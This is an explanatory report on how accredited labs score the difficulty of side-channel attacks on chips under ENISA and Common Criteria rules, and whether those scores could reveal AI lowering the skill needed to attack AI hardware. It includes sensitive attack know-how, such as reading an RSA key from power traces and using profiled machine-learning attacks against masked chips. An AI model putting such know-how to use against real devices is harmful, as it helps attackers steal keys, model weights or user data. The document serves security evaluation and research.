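# Could side-channel evaluation labs measure whether AI lowers the skill needed to attack AI hardware?

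## What is a side-channel attack, and what does an evaluation lab do?

A side-channel attack recovers secret information from a device by measuring physical signals such as its power use, its electromagnetic emissions or the time it takes to work. These signals, called side channels, unintentionally carry information because they depend on the data the device processes. Bank cards, passports and phones contain chips that hold secret keys. An attacker who gets hold of one can measure it for as long as they like, so chip makers build in protections. Accredited laboratories test those protections by attacking the chip themselves. When an attack works, they score the effort an outsider would need to repeat it, based on time, expertise, knowledge of the product, samples and equipment.

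Of the items on that list, expertise seems the most likely to change because of artificial intelligence. The devices that run AI models have side channels too, and AI tools might let less skilled people exploit them. Labs that already score expertise might be able to measure such a change, or their method might suit little besides bank cards.

### How power use can reveal a secret

RSA, a method of encryption and digital signature, is a simple example. To decrypt a message, a device raises a number M to a secret power d and keeps the remainder after dividing by a public number n. A real d has hundreds of digits, so the device cannot multiply M by itself d times. In one common shortcut, the device goes through the binary digits of d from left to right. At each digit it squares its running result, and if the digit is 1 it also multiplies by M.

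Suppose d is 13, which is 1101 in binary. The running result goes from M to M³, then M⁶, then M¹³. The device squares and multiplies at the first, second and fourth digits, but only squares at the third. An attacker can record the device's power use while this happens. A single recording of the signal during one operation is called a trace. Because the extra multiplication takes time and power, the trace shows two long steps, a short step and a long step. The attacker reads each long step as a 1 and the short step as a 0, which gives the key, 1101.

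RSA itself remains unbroken. Cryptographers base the case for its security on what an attacker could compute from the public numbers and the encrypted messages, which leaves out what happens inside the chip. Two programs can compute the same formula but leak quite different information. In *Implementation Attacks on High-Security Devices*, a university lecture on how labs work, Herbst calls the bare RSA formula too inaccurate for any meaningful side-channel analysis, so the evaluator has to know how the particular product carries it out.

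Designers have answers to the leak in the example. They can make the device do the same operations for every digit, or mix fresh random numbers into the calculation so that its inner values change from run to run. What remains is usually fainter. Power use may still vary slightly with the values themselves, too little to see in one trace, and the attacker then needs many traces and statistics to find the pattern. Herbst's checklist for preparing a sample asks whether it could yield more than five million. Protection against one signal may also fail against another: ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), the guide that labs use to rate attacks, warns that chips protected against power analysis may still leak through electromagnetic emission. (ENISA is the European Union's cybersecurity agency.)

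### Learning from a copy

Statistical attacks need a leakage model, a rule that links the data inside the device to the signal outside. ENISA sorts attacks by where that rule comes from. In a non-profiled attack, the attacker assumes a rule from experience, for instance that power use rises with the number of 1s in a value. In a profiled attack, the attacker first learns how a copy of the device with known secrets leaks, then applies the result to the target.

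A profiling attack requires a copy of the target device whose secrets the attacker knows or can set. If the maker tightly controls such copies, an outsider may have nothing to learn from. An attacker who has one no longer depends on a good guess about how the chip leaks. The older template attack still assumes that the measurements for each value scatter around an average in a bell curve. Machine-learning profiling drops that assumption and trains a model, often a neural network, to sort the raw traces directly.

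An "AI-assisted" attack can mean one that uses a neural network to sort traces, or one in which the attacker uses an AI assistant, a language model or agent that explains, plans, writes code or runs analysis. The neural network takes over part of the statistics, but somebody still has to obtain the device and the copy, take good measurements and notice when the training has gone wrong. An assistant could help with the thinking behind any of those steps, though it does not supply the hardware. One attacker may well use both, for example by asking an assistant for the code that trains the network.

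The two need separate measurements because they could affect the skill barrier differently. The skill barrier is the least expertise a person needs to carry out a given attack, other resources being equal. If a neural network recovers a key from a tenth of the traces, the attack takes fewer resources, but training the network may have required an expert, in which case the skill barrier has not changed. Detecting a change requires testing people with and without an AI tool under the same conditions. The difference in what they achieve is usually called uplift.

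### From security target to certificate

Labs do this work under the Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets the rules for the EUCC, the EU certification scheme based on that standard. The developer applies for the certificate and supplies the product and the evidence. An evaluation lab, officially called an ITSEF, does the testing. A certification body reviews the lab's work and issues the certificate. Developers may not certify their own products. SOG-IS's *JIL Minimum ITSEF Requirements* (2020), written for the European arrangement that preceded the EUCC, requires a smartcard lab to have the skilled staff and equipment to carry out the known types of attack.

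Herbst's example is the secure processing unit in a phone processor, Qualcomm's Snapdragon 855. The unit is a walled-off subsystem with its own start-up code. The evaluation process starts with the security target, a document in which the developer states what the product is and what security it claims. Qualcomm's lists 36 functional requirements, including AES encryption, the erasure of old keys and resistance to physical probing. The part under test is called the target of evaluation. For common kinds of product, developers can build on a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for the whole category.

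The lab then drafts a test plan from the design documents, source code and official guidance, and agrees on it with the certification body. It may revise the plan as results come in. For the Snapdragon unit, Herbst's plan includes side-channel attacks, reverse engineering and fault injection (disturbing the chip to cause errors an attacker can exploit).

During testing, the lab has privileges that no ordinary attacker has. The developer explains the protections and may provide an open sample, a device on which the lab can run its own code or switch off some protections. It may also provide a sample with known secrets, whose secret data the evaluator knows or can set. Herbst advises evaluators to do what only an evaluator can. This saves time, since a lab can take a protected calculation apart piece by piece, while an outsider would have to defeat every protection at once. The lab's own success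 is therefore weak evidence of how hard the attack would be for anyone else.

For each attack that works, the lab estimates what an outsider would need to devise and demonstrate it (identification) and then to repeat it on another device from a script (exploitation). The lab assigns points to each phase, and the total is the attack potential, a score for the overall effort. The lab justifies its figures in an evaluation technical report, and the developer can challenge them. If they cannot agree, ENISA gives the final decision to the certification body. The score is therefore a reasoned estimate, made without observing an outsider of the stated skill attempt the attack.

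If the lab finds an attack that is too easy for the claimed level, the product fails in its current form. The developer can change the product, make an optional protection compulsory in the user guidance, or claim a lower level. Once the product passes, the certification body checks the report against the evidence and, if satisfied, issues a certificate, normally for no more than five years. The devices on sale must then be identical to the one the lab tested.

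### Five levels, four tiers of attacker

How hard the lab tries depends on the level of vulnerability analysis the developer has chosen. The Common Criteria number these levels from 1 to 5, in a family of requirements called AVA_VAN. ETSI's *Cyber Security (CYBER); Methods and Protocols for Security; Part 3* (2025), a specification from the European telecommunications standards body, matches each level to a tier of attacker and to the evidence the lab receives. The EUCC groups the five levels into two assurance grades.

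| Level | Attacker the product must resist | What the lab receives | EUCC grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Basic | The security target, the user guidance, the product and public information | Substantial |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Basic | The above, with the functional specification, design and security architecture | Substantial |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-basic | The above, with selected parts of the implementation and the results of basic design tests | High |
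| AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | The above, with the whole implementation | High |
| AVA_VAN.5 | High | The same as for AVA_VAN.4 | High |

Each tier represents total effort, and expertise is only one part of it. An attack that takes a specialist a week can fall in the same tier as one that takes a less skilled person several months with expensive equipment. A change of tier therefore does not by itself show that the skill needed has changed.

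Products also carry a broader grade, the Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), which is easy to mistake for a measure of strength. In *A Systematic Appraisal of Side Channel Evaluation Strategies*, Azouaoui, Bellizia and colleagues warn that a higher EAL only means that someone has checked the developer's claims more rigorously. They point to the AVA_VAN level for practical security. The Snapdragon unit combined a middling EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5.

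Even at the top level, labs have limited time to search for weaknesses. ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip at AVA_VAN.5, after the paper analysis, and one to three for a product built on an already certified chip. A lab can depart from these figures if it explains why to the certification body. At lower levels, the search is also narrower. In its guidance, FMV, the Swedish agency that handles certification, asks labs to report leftover weaknesses only one tier above the level tested. If AI tools did make attacks easier, those weaknesses would presumably be the first to matter.

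ETSI warns developers that attackers refine and share their methods, which reduces the expertise or equipment an attack needs. A product that resists high-potential attackers at its release may therefore in time resist only basic ones. Under the EUCC, if the threats to a certified product change but the product does not, the certification body can order a new assessment and then confirm, replace or withdraw the certificate.

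### Where the rules came from

The scoring system grew out of the smartcard industry. *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards*, a conference talk by Merle, the technical manager of an evaluation lab, describes an informal group called the International Security Certification Initiative, in which chip and card makers, software developers, labs, certification bodies and service providers exchanged information. Its members wanted different labs to reach comparable results. They also thought smartcards needed their own rating table, because researchers attacked the cards so intensively that methods changed extremely fast, and powerful attacks were not necessarily costly.

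That work passed to the JIL Hardware Attacks Subgroup (JHAS), part of SOG-IS, the agreement under which European countries recognised each other's Common Criteria certificates. JHAS publishes the rating method and, as Azouaoui and colleagues report, keeps a confidential list of attacks that labs must consider. Eurosmart, which runs the group, says on its page *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup* that JHAS is industry-led and that its director comes from the chip maker ST Microelectronics. Chip makers therefore help decide how difficult an attack on a chip is rated. Labs and certification bodies also take part, which is some check on the chip makers' influence, but outsiders cannot inspect the list.

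The EUCC builds on the SOG-IS framework, which 17 member states already used, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *EU Launches First Cybersecurity Certification for Digital Products*. Certification under the new scheme opened on 27 February 2025, and ENISA's *First EUCC Cybersecurity Certificates Set Sails from France* (2025) announced the first two certificates that April.

ENISA's rating guide for smartcards, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), is an edited version of the JHAS document. Its web page marks version 2 as applicable from 16 December 2025, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), which made version 2 binding, entered into force on 29 December. Certifications already under way could continue under the earlier version.

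### What an attacker might want from AI hardware

AI hardware means the physical devices that run trained models. Edge accelerators, the smallest, are chips that run a model inside a camera, a car or a sensor. Embedded GPUs are compact graphics processors that do the same for robots and other machines with heavier workloads. Data-centre GPUs run the large models that people use over the internet. Anyone can buy an edge device and measure it at home. A data-centre GPU in service sits in a guarded building, although an attacker with enough money could buy the same type of GPU to study.

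Such a device may hold several things worth stealing:

- The model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Whoever has them can run the model without paying for the training.
- Its architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers. This is worth less than the weights but may help someone build a rival or prepare another attack.
- The inputs of its users, such as a medical image or a private question.
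- The device's cryptographic keys, which may protect the stored model, approve software updates or prove that the device is genuine.

Of the secrets on AI hardware, only the cryptographic keys closely resemble what smartcard labs are used to. An AES key is 128 to 256 bits long, and a recovered key either works or doesn't. A large model can have hundreds of billions of weights, and a rough copy might be enough for a thief, so it is harder to tell whether an attack on weights has succeeded.

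The certification rules reflect the older kind of target. Under the EUCC, a product can normally reach AVA_VAN.4 or 5 only if it falls within a recognised technical domain or under a specially listed protection profile. The two domains cover smartcards and similar devices, and hardware with security boxes, such as payment terminals. The European Commission's list of recommended protection profiles includes passports, tachographs and secure subsystems within larger chips, but no AI accelerator. In Herbst's example, the test plan for the Snapdragon 855 excludes the processor's AI features. The tests cover only a unit evaluated at the highest level, although a phone with that chip can run a neural network a few millimetres from it.

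## How does a lab score the difficulty of an attack?

When an attack works, the lab awards points for six things an attacker would need: time, expertise, knowledge of the product, copies of it, equipment and special test samples. It scores each one twice, once for identification and once for exploitation, and adds up the points. Scarcer resources earn more points, so a higher total means a harder attack. An attack that a beginner could work out in an afternoon with cheap tools, and that another beginner could repeat just as quickly, would score 7. To pass at AVA_VAN.5, the top level, a product must withstand every attack the lab tries that would score below 31.

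### Two attackers and a script

The general Common Criteria method does not separate the two phases. ENISA separates them for smartcards because people who rely on the certificates, such as banks that issue cards, need to know both how hard it would be to find an attack and how hard it would be for others to repeat it once the instructions are online.

Identification includes building any test equipment and ends with a script, a step-by-step description of the attack. The script lists the equipment, the mathematical techniques, and details such as the exact moment and the spot on the chip at which to disturb a calculation. ENISA assumes that a different attacker carries out the exploitation. The first attacker may have had to reverse-engineer the chip to find the right moment, while the second only has to measure time.

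Some of the first attacker's requirements are not counted again for the second attacker, who works from the first one's script. If the first attacker needed confidential design documents, the script contains whatever mattered in them, so the lab does not normally count them again when it scores exploitation. The same applies to analysis software written during identification. If the first attacker extracts a master key that every copy of the product shares, exploitation scores zero because the key is in the script. In most attacks, though, the second attacker still needs time, a target and some equipment.

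ENISA calls this full sharing a worst case. Criminal gangs that compete with each other might well keep a profitable script to themselves.

PSA Certified (2024), a certification scheme for chips in connected devices, uses the smartcard points system. In its example, an expert with restricted documents scores 10 points for spending a few days finding a flaw in the way a device checks its start-up software. A layman then runs a script that exploits the flaw, in under an hour and with standard equipment, which adds 2 points for a total of 12. This attack takes an expert to find but no particular skill to repeat, so anyone measuring whether AI has lowered the skill barrier has to specify which task they mean.

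ENISA adds the scores for the two phases because both are part of the complete attack. An attack that is hard to find but trivial to repeat can therefore get the same total as one that is easy to find but laborious to repeat.

Labs often estimate the exploitation phase instead of carrying it out. They can also stop identification early if the rest of the attack is realistic. For instance, a lab that has recovered a few bytes of a key must explain how an attacker would get the remaining bytes, perhaps by taking more measurements or trying every possibility.

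### The points

These are the values in version 2 of ENISA's guide, with the most demanding level of each factor first:

| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Over four months | 6 | 10 |
| | Over a month | 5 | 8 |
| | Under a month | 3 | 6 |
| | Under a week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under a day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| Expertise | Multiple expert | 7 | 6 |
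| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Critical+ | 9 | Not practical |
| | Critical | 6 | 5 |
| | Sensitive | 4 | 3 |
| | Restricted | 2 | 2 |
| | Public | 0 | 0 |
| Copies of the product | Over 100 | 3 | 6 |
| | Under 100 | 2 | 4 |
| | Under 30 | 1 | 2 |
| | Under 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
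| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | None | 0 | 0 |
| Open samples or samples with known secrets | Critical | 9 | Not allowed |
| | Sensitive | 5 | Not allowed |
| | Restricted | 2 | Not allowed |
| | Public or not needed | 0 | Not allowed |

A lab can also call an attack "not practical" if it would need too much time, too many copies, or information or secrets that nobody could realistically get. The attack then counts as high regardless of its other points. Expertise has no "not practical" level, and even the rarest skill adds at most 7 points to identification and 6 to exploitation.

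**Time** means the attacker's time. ENISA notes that an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product, so a lab that claims an attack takes "over four months" has to extrapolate from measurements rather than rely on a hunch or a lucky success. PSA Certified counts eight hours a day for a person's work and twenty-four for a script. If the attack depends on guessing a password, the lab counts the time needed for an even chance of success.

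How long an attack can take and still be useful depends on what the secret is worth. If a card holds only its own keys and the issuer deactivates them within days of a reported loss, an attack that takes a week is useless. But an attack that takes a year may still be worthwhile if the card holds keys that work across a whole system. Where a lab needs a general limit, ENISA suggests three to five years, which is about how long issuers use a generation of cards before replacing it.

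The **knowledge** score depends on how closely the developer guards the information. Restricted information is shared with other organisations under a non-disclosure agreement. Sensitive information stays with particular teams, critical information has stronger physical and electronic protection, and only a few individuals know critical+ information. The score doesn't measure how hard the information is to understand. A design document could earn 0 points for an open-source product and 6 for a secret one, even if reading it took the same skill.

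**Copies** matter because some attacks work only sometimes, destroy chips or need data from several devices. ENISA sets the number of copies at which an attack stops being practical based on n, the number of units the maker plans to build. For identification, the limit is the smaller of 2,000 and n/(1 + (log n)²). For exploitation, it is the smaller of 500 and n/(1 + (log n)³). If the maker plans to build 20,000 units, the limits are 1,025 copies for identification and 248 for exploitation. If the chip's package is part of the target of evaluation and is hard to remove safely, the lab can add up to 2 points for identification and 4 for exploitation.

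Labs score **equipment** mainly by purchase price. Equipment costing up to €10,000 is standard, up to €200,000 is specialised, and anything more expensive is bespoke. ENISA lists a PC, signal analysis tools and even a high-end graphics card as standard, but a high-end oscilloscope and a workstation for recording electromagnetic signals as specialised. In a side-channel attack, the measuring equipment will therefore often determine the equipment score, even if the computing hardware is cheap.

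A lab may rate complex custom analysis software as bespoke equipment, or it may instead count the time and expertise that went into writing it. Two labs could therefore rate the same work under different factors, and the lab that counted the writing would report a higher level of expertise.

Open samples and samples with known secrets count only in identification, since the second attacker may not use them. The lab calculates one total for the attack it carried out, including points for the samples it used, and another for what it estimates an attacker would have needed without them. The lower total normally applies. ENISA expects the two to be close and asks for further analysis if they are not.

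An exception applies to attacks that would be impractical without the samples. The lab must rate such an attack as not practical if the samples are not public and the developer formally states that users of the real product cannot reach the function the lab used. This exception matters a lot for profiled attacks, including those that use machine learning, because they need a copy of the product to learn from.

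### What makes someone an expert

ENISA defines expertise by what a person can do in at least one relevant field, such as side-channel analysis, cryptography, fault injection or reverse engineering.

- A **layman** has no particular expertise.
- A **proficient** attacker can follow an existing procedure, provided that it describes any adjustable settings in detail, as a user manual would. They also have basic knowledge, training or experience of the algorithms, hardware and security ideas involved. Someone also qualifies if they have enough practice to run off-the-shelf equipment from its manual.
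- An **expert** can implement a newly published attack from a paper or patent, devise a new one, or rework a complex established attack to suit a new target or protection. They also have deep knowledge or extensive training or experience. Being able to run complex tools that the manual alone cannot teach is enough too, for example where the operator needs materials science to interpret images along the way.
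- **Multiple expert** means that the attack needs experts in two or more strictly different fields. ENISA keeps this level for very specific cases.

The main difference between a proficient attacker and an expert is that the first can follow a method and adjust its settings, while the second can change the method itself. The rating therefore depends partly on what others have already written down. If someone publishes a detailed procedure for an attack that used to need an expert, a proficient attacker may now be able to carry it out, even though the chip is as well protected as before. An AI assistant could have the same effect if it could turn a research paper into a working procedure for a particular chip.

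ENISA leaves ambiguous cases between "proficient" and "expert" to the lab. The lab can still rate an attack as expert if the published procedure is very complex to carry out. It can rate an attack as proficient if no exact procedure exists but a simple, available one differs only in insignificant ways.

Labs also have to discount their own experience. A team that has evaluated several similar chips may have detailed in-house procedures that nobody else has seen, which make the attack routine for that team. But the rating must reflect how difficult the attack would be for someone outside the lab.

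When an attack needs several kinds of skill, the lab normally rates expertise by the highest level required. ENISA gives the example of a focused ion beam station, a machine that can cut and rewire a chip's circuits, which takes an expert to operate even in a simple, well-described attack. If an AI tool made the mathematics of such an attack easy enough for a beginner, the expertise rating would stay the same because the machine would still need an expert operator. The skill barrier for the whole attack would also be unchanged, but the rating would not show that one part of the work had become much easier.

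### From points to a verdict

The total falls into one of five bands:

| Total | The product resists attackers with |
|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rated attack potential |
| 16–20 | Basic attack potential |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-basic attack potential |
| 25–30 | Moderate attack potential |
| 31 and above | High attack potential |

The bands describe which attackers the product resists. If the easiest successful attack scores 26, the product resists attackers of moderate potential but not high potential, so it can pass at AVA_VAN.4 but fails at AVA_VAN.5.

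The easiest successful attack determines whether a device passes. Under PSA Certified, which sets its own pass marks, a device fails if one attack within the relevant range succeeds, even if it resists harder ones. An attack made of several steps gets a single score for the whole path. Two steps of two days each take four days together, which still counts as under a week, so adding separate scores for the steps would exaggerate the difficulty.

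Common Criteria's general evaluation manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), lets the evaluator skip calculating a total score unless there is doubt about whether an attacker of the relevant tier could succeed. For weaknesses that go into the report, however, it calls for the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment involved, and the value assigned to each. These entries would be more useful than the totals to anyone studying skill.

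A single point can decide a certificate, and the difference between "proficient" and "expert" is 3 points in identification alone. Developers therefore have a reason to dispute scores, and the certification body makes the final decision. If the dispute concerns an extrapolation, such as the time a full attack would take, the lab must do extra testing and tell the certification body. The lab must add this testing to the planned work and may not drop tests of other attacks to make room for it.

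### An AES key for 26 points

In the talk *Who tells you that your secure product is actually secure?*, Thiebeauld (2015), the head of the security company eShard, scored an attack on a secure element, a protected chip that stores keys. The attacker extracts a complete AES key with a statistical method such as correlation power analysis, which compares the chip's measured power use with what an assumed leakage rule predicts. Thiebeauld names no product, so this is presumably an illustration rather than a record of a particular evaluation.

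| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Critical: 6 | Public: 0 |
| Copies of the product | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 17 | 9 |

The sums are correct, and ENISA's current guide assigns the same points to the same levels. The total of 26 is in the moderate band, 5 points short of the 31 that Thiebeauld says is required. The slide has no row for open samples, which amounts to giving them 0 points.

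The first attacker is an expert with closely guarded design information who needs up to a month. The second is proficient, needs no secret information and finishes within a day. Both need a specialised bench, which scores one point more for the second attacker because the table gives equipment slightly more points in exploitation.

Six of the 26 points come from the secrecy of the design. If the design became public, the same attack would score 20, which is in the basic band. The product would drop two bands even though attackers would be no more skilled and the attack would require no less skill.

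### How much of a total is expertise?

In Thiebeauld's example, expertise accounts for 7 of the 26 points, equipment for another 7, and time and knowledge for 6 each. In PSA Certified's start-up example, expertise accounts for 5 of the 12 points.

Expertise can contribute at most 13 points, for an attack that needs multiple experts in both phases. An attack that needs a single expert in each phase gets 9. Neither score is enough on its own to lift an attack out of the 0–15 band. A product would therefore still get no rating if only a handful of specialists in the world could attack it, but they could do so in minutes on one cheap device with no special tools or information.

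Adjacent skill levels differ by 2 or 3 points, and the rated bands below "high" are 4 to 6 points wide. Whether a change in skill moves an attack into another band therefore depends on the attack's starting score. If an attack that once needed an expert to devise now needs only a proficient person, its score falls by 3 points. A drop from 25 to 22 moves it into a lower band, but a drop from 30 to 27 does not.

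Each level covers a wide range of skill. A researcher who can just about reproduce a recent paper and the person who invented the method both count as experts, which scores 5 points. A tool that saved an attacker several years of training would leave the score unchanged if the attack still needed someone at the lower end of "expert".

The lab scores the path with the lowest total, which may not be the path that needs the least skill. Suppose an expert could devise an attack in a few hours, for 5 points of expertise and 1 of time, while a proficient attacker would need six weeks, for 2 points of expertise and 5 of time. The expert's path scores 6 points on these two factors and the proficient attacker's scores 7. If the other factors are equal, the lab reports that the attack needs an expert, even though a proficient attacker could also do it.

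If the expert instead needed three weeks, that path would score 8 points, and the lab would report the slower, less skilled path, which scores 7. The recorded level of expertise could therefore change because experts had become faster or slower, even if the minimum skill needed had stayed the same. To measure that minimum, a lab would have to hold time and the other resources fixed, which the rating rules do not require.

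### Why a score can fall while the chip stays the same

Sometimes a lab has to develop a new type of attack, perhaps with new equipment, and can then use it on other products. It would be odd to count that development work in the difficulty score for every later attacker, since the attack already exists, but also odd to stop counting it the day after the first success.

Under ENISA's guidance, the identification score includes the time and, where relevant, the expertise that went into creating the attack, but only until a cut-off date. The relevant certification body sets this date, which is then harmonised across the EUCC scheme. The JHAS document that ENISA adapted calls an attack that has reached this point "mature". ENISA sets no standard interval, so the timing is a matter of judgement.

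In an invented example, an expert takes over a month to develop a new method, which scores 5 points for expertise and 5 for time. The other factors add 23, so the total is 33 and the chip passes at AVA_VAN.5. Later the method is declared mature, and applying it to this chip takes a proficient attacker less than a week, which scores 2 points for expertise and 2 for time. The total drops to 27, and the same chip would fail. If the method still needed substantial adaptation to the chip, that work would still score points and the total would drop less.

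The cut-off makes an effect of AI harder to detect. An attack probably gets easier gradually, as people publish code and explain the method to each other, but part of that change appears in the scores all at once, on a date that officials chose. If AI assistants improved over the same period, comparing total scores before and after that date could not separate their effect from the cut-off's.

Scores can also fall for other reasons. PSA Certified expects bespoke equipment to become specialised and specialised equipment to become standard as prices fall. Common Criteria warns that information and sophisticated tools on the internet may substantially increase what a given attacker can do.

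The table also changes over time. The version Merle presented assigned 6 points to a critical open sample, compared with 9 today, and had no separate step for attacks that need between 10 and 30 copies. Totals from different years are therefore not always on the same scale.

A product's certificate reflects these changes only if a lab evaluates the product again. A developer who makes a minor change to a product can have the certificate maintained, but the Joint Interpretation Library's *Assurance Continuity Practical Cases for Smart Cards and similar devices* points out that maintenance gives no assurance against attack methods discovered since certification. Products can stay in use long after they are certified. Eurosmart (2022) notes that passports and identity cards usually remain valid for ten years and considers some "security erosion" of their embedded software inevitable.

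Under the EUCC rules, as reproduced by Lexaris, when somebody requests a re-assessment of an unchanged product, it goes back to the lab that did the previous evaluation. The lab reuses the results that still apply and concentrates on the areas that new threats might affect, above all the vulnerability analysis. The same lab therefore judges the same chip twice, some years apart. This is the closest the scheme comes to a before-and-after comparison, although the lab's staff, the published attacks and the price of equipment may all have changed between the two evaluations, along with the AI tools.

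## How do the scoring rules treat attacks that use machine learning?

ENISA requires labs to consider side-channel attacks that use machine learning, and it explains how to score an attack that first requires training a model. The score depends heavily on whether an outsider could obtain a device to use for the training. ENISA has no corresponding rule for an attacker with an AI assistant, so a lab would have to score the assistant under factors meant for people, software and laboratory equipment.

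### What machine learning adds to an attack

ENISA's guide includes machine learning among its example attacks. Labs must consider every example for each product, but they carry out only the ones that suit it. They agree on the choice with the certification body and may add attacks of their own. The guide only outlines each attack and refers readers to the certification bodies for details and example ratings, so an outsider cannot look up how many points a lab gave a real machine-learning attack.

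Template attacks assume that the measurements follow a bell curve, and ENISA warns that they may work poorly or not at all when the measurements don't. Machine-learning attacks exploit the same link between the secret data and the signal without making that assumption.

The difference matters for chips that use masking. A masked chip combines each secret value with fresh random numbers and handles the resulting pieces separately, so an attacker who learns one piece learns nothing about the secret. Non-profiled attackers can use higher-order analysis, which combines measurements from several moments of the same calculation. ENISA warns that machine-learning profiling can defeat even chips that resist higher-order analysis. If a lab tried only non-profiled attacks on such a chip and they failed, that would be weak evidence that the chip is secure.

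ENISA also considers machine learning particularly suited to public-key methods such as RSA, where higher-order analysis seems very difficult to apply. During identification, the attacker trains a neural network to distinguish the steps of the calculation. During exploitation, the attacker uses the network to distinguish those steps on the target from a single trace.

Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, is more cautious. Its *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Cryptography* reports that the vast majority of work has dealt with ciphers such as AES, which use the same key to encrypt and decrypt. BSI found very few or no results for public-key methods and started a research project to fill the gap. The two agencies may be drawing on different evidence, since evaluation labs do not publish most of what they find.

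Training counts as part of identification, so the second attacker receives a trained network along with the script. That person still has to record a usable trace but doesn't need to know how to train a network. A tool that made training easier would therefore mostly affect the identification score.

### The price of a device to learn from

ENISA has a procedure for scoring attacks that use supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. It covers template attacks as well as neural networks, since both learn from a copy of the target device whose secrets are known.

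If the ordinary product already gives its user full control of the input and output data, ENISA does not treat it as a sample with known secrets, and the lab adds no points. Otherwise the points depend on how closely the developer guards the sample. A sample that other companies can get under a non-disclosure agreement adds 2 points, one that the developer gives out in small numbers to those with a strict need adds 5, and one that never leaves the developer adds 9. Lending a sample to an evaluation lab does not lower its rating.

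The lab must justify its request for a sample in advance by explaining the planned test, describing how the attack would work without the sample, and estimating the score with and without it. ENISA tells the parties to decline routine requests that aren't tied to a particular attack, so a lab would rarely get a sample just to train a network and see what it finds. If a lab reuses an advantage it gained from open samples in an earlier evaluation, it must count the points for those samples too.

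In a hypothetical scoring example, a lab trains a neural network on a sample with known secrets and uses it to recover the key of an ordinary card. The lab estimates that an outsider could gather the training data from ordinary cards instead, but with much more work.

| Factor | With the sample | Without the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a month: 3 | Over four months: 6 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Expert: 5 |
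| Knowledge of the product | Restricted: 2 | Restricted: 2 |
| Copies of the product | Under 10: 0 | Under 30: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 3 |
| Sample with known secrets | Sensitive: 5 | Not needed: 0 |
| Identification total | 18 | 17 |
| Exploitation total | 9 | 9 |
| Attack potential | 27 | 26 |

In both cases, exploitation scores 9 points because a proficient attacker with a specialised bench repeats the attack within a day. The lower total applies, so the attack scores 26. This puts it in the moderate band, too low for AVA_VAN.5.

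Suppose that nobody could gather the training data from ordinary cards. ENISA regards a supervised attack as not practical if the attacker cannot carry out the learning phase, so the right-hand column no longer has a total. The exception for attacks that are impractical without special samples then applies if the sample is not public, as is the case here, and the developer formally states that users cannot reach the function the lab used. The lab then discards the left-hand total too. The attack counts as not practical, and the card gets a high rating for it even though the lab recovered the key. Without that statement, the attack scores 27 and the card fails at AVA_VAN.5. ENISA requires a reassessment if the developer later changes the statement.

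The exception is reasonable because it would be unfair to fail a product for an attack that only a privileged lab could carry out. But it means that a certificate can depend on the developer's control of its samples, and a leaked or stolen sample would undermine the certificate. ENISA tells labs to consider theft and collusion when they rate samples.

An attacker might also learn from a **sibling product**, which ENISA defines as a product already on the market that shares relevant features with the one under test but has fewer protections switched on or more functions available. When a lab uses a feature of an open sample, the developer has to analyse whether a sibling product also offers that feature. If one does and the threat is real, the lab adjusts the points for the sample to reflect how easily an attacker could get the sibling.

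In the invented example, if anyone could buy the sibling and it was already known to be a good substitute, the sample's 5 points would fall to 0. The total would then be 22, in the enhanced-basic band. If the sibling were on open sale but nobody had publicly identified it as a substitute, ENISA would rate it as restricted, to account for the effort of discovering that it works as one. This would add 2 points, for a total of 24. The exception also covers restricted samples, so a developer might try to rely on it even though the sibling is on open sale. ENISA leaves unclear whether this is allowed.

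The same network could therefore lead to a score of 22, 24 or 27, or to no practical attack at all, and the first attacker would be an expert in every case. Anyone using total scores to measure how AI affects the skill needed would first have to check that access to training devices had stayed the same.

Some machine-learning attacks need no such device. *Taking AI-Based Side-Channel Attacks to a New Dimension* (Meier, Valencia and colleagues, 2025) reports a method that significantly improves unprofiled attacks, and its software is free. The supervised-learning procedure does not apply to these attacks. They would score 0 for samples, and the developer could not make them impractical by locking its samples away.

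### Graphics cards and analysis software

The hardware for training a network hardly affects the score. A high-end graphics card counts as standard equipment. One that costs more than €10,000 would count as specialised, but the measuring bench usually does already. Ten times as much computing power might therefore leave the equipment score unchanged, though it could shorten the attack, which might lower the time score.

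Software is harder to classify. Simple attack scripts are standard, more extensive programs are specialised, and very sophisticated software can be bespoke. If the lab counts custom analysis software as time and expertise, it cannot also count the same work as equipment.

This choice can affect more than one row of the table. ENISA notes that an attack with bespoke equipment should be rated at moderate potential or above. If a lab classed the training software as bespoke, that might raise the attack's rating above enhanced-basic. If the lab counted the programming as expertise instead, this minimum would not apply, even though the programmer would need the same skill.

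Fewer attackers now need to write that software. ENISA's example of bespoke software is an advanced analysis tool that nobody can buy. *A Deep Dive into Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis* (Picek, 2025) lists several tools that people can download or buy, including a free one from Google and a commercial one from the security company Riscure. Google's tool comes with a network that its makers selected from more than 1,000 candidates. It would be hard to argue that a lab's ordinary profiling software is still bespoke when comparable tools are available. ENISA expects labs to discuss doubtful cases with the European group that oversees certification.

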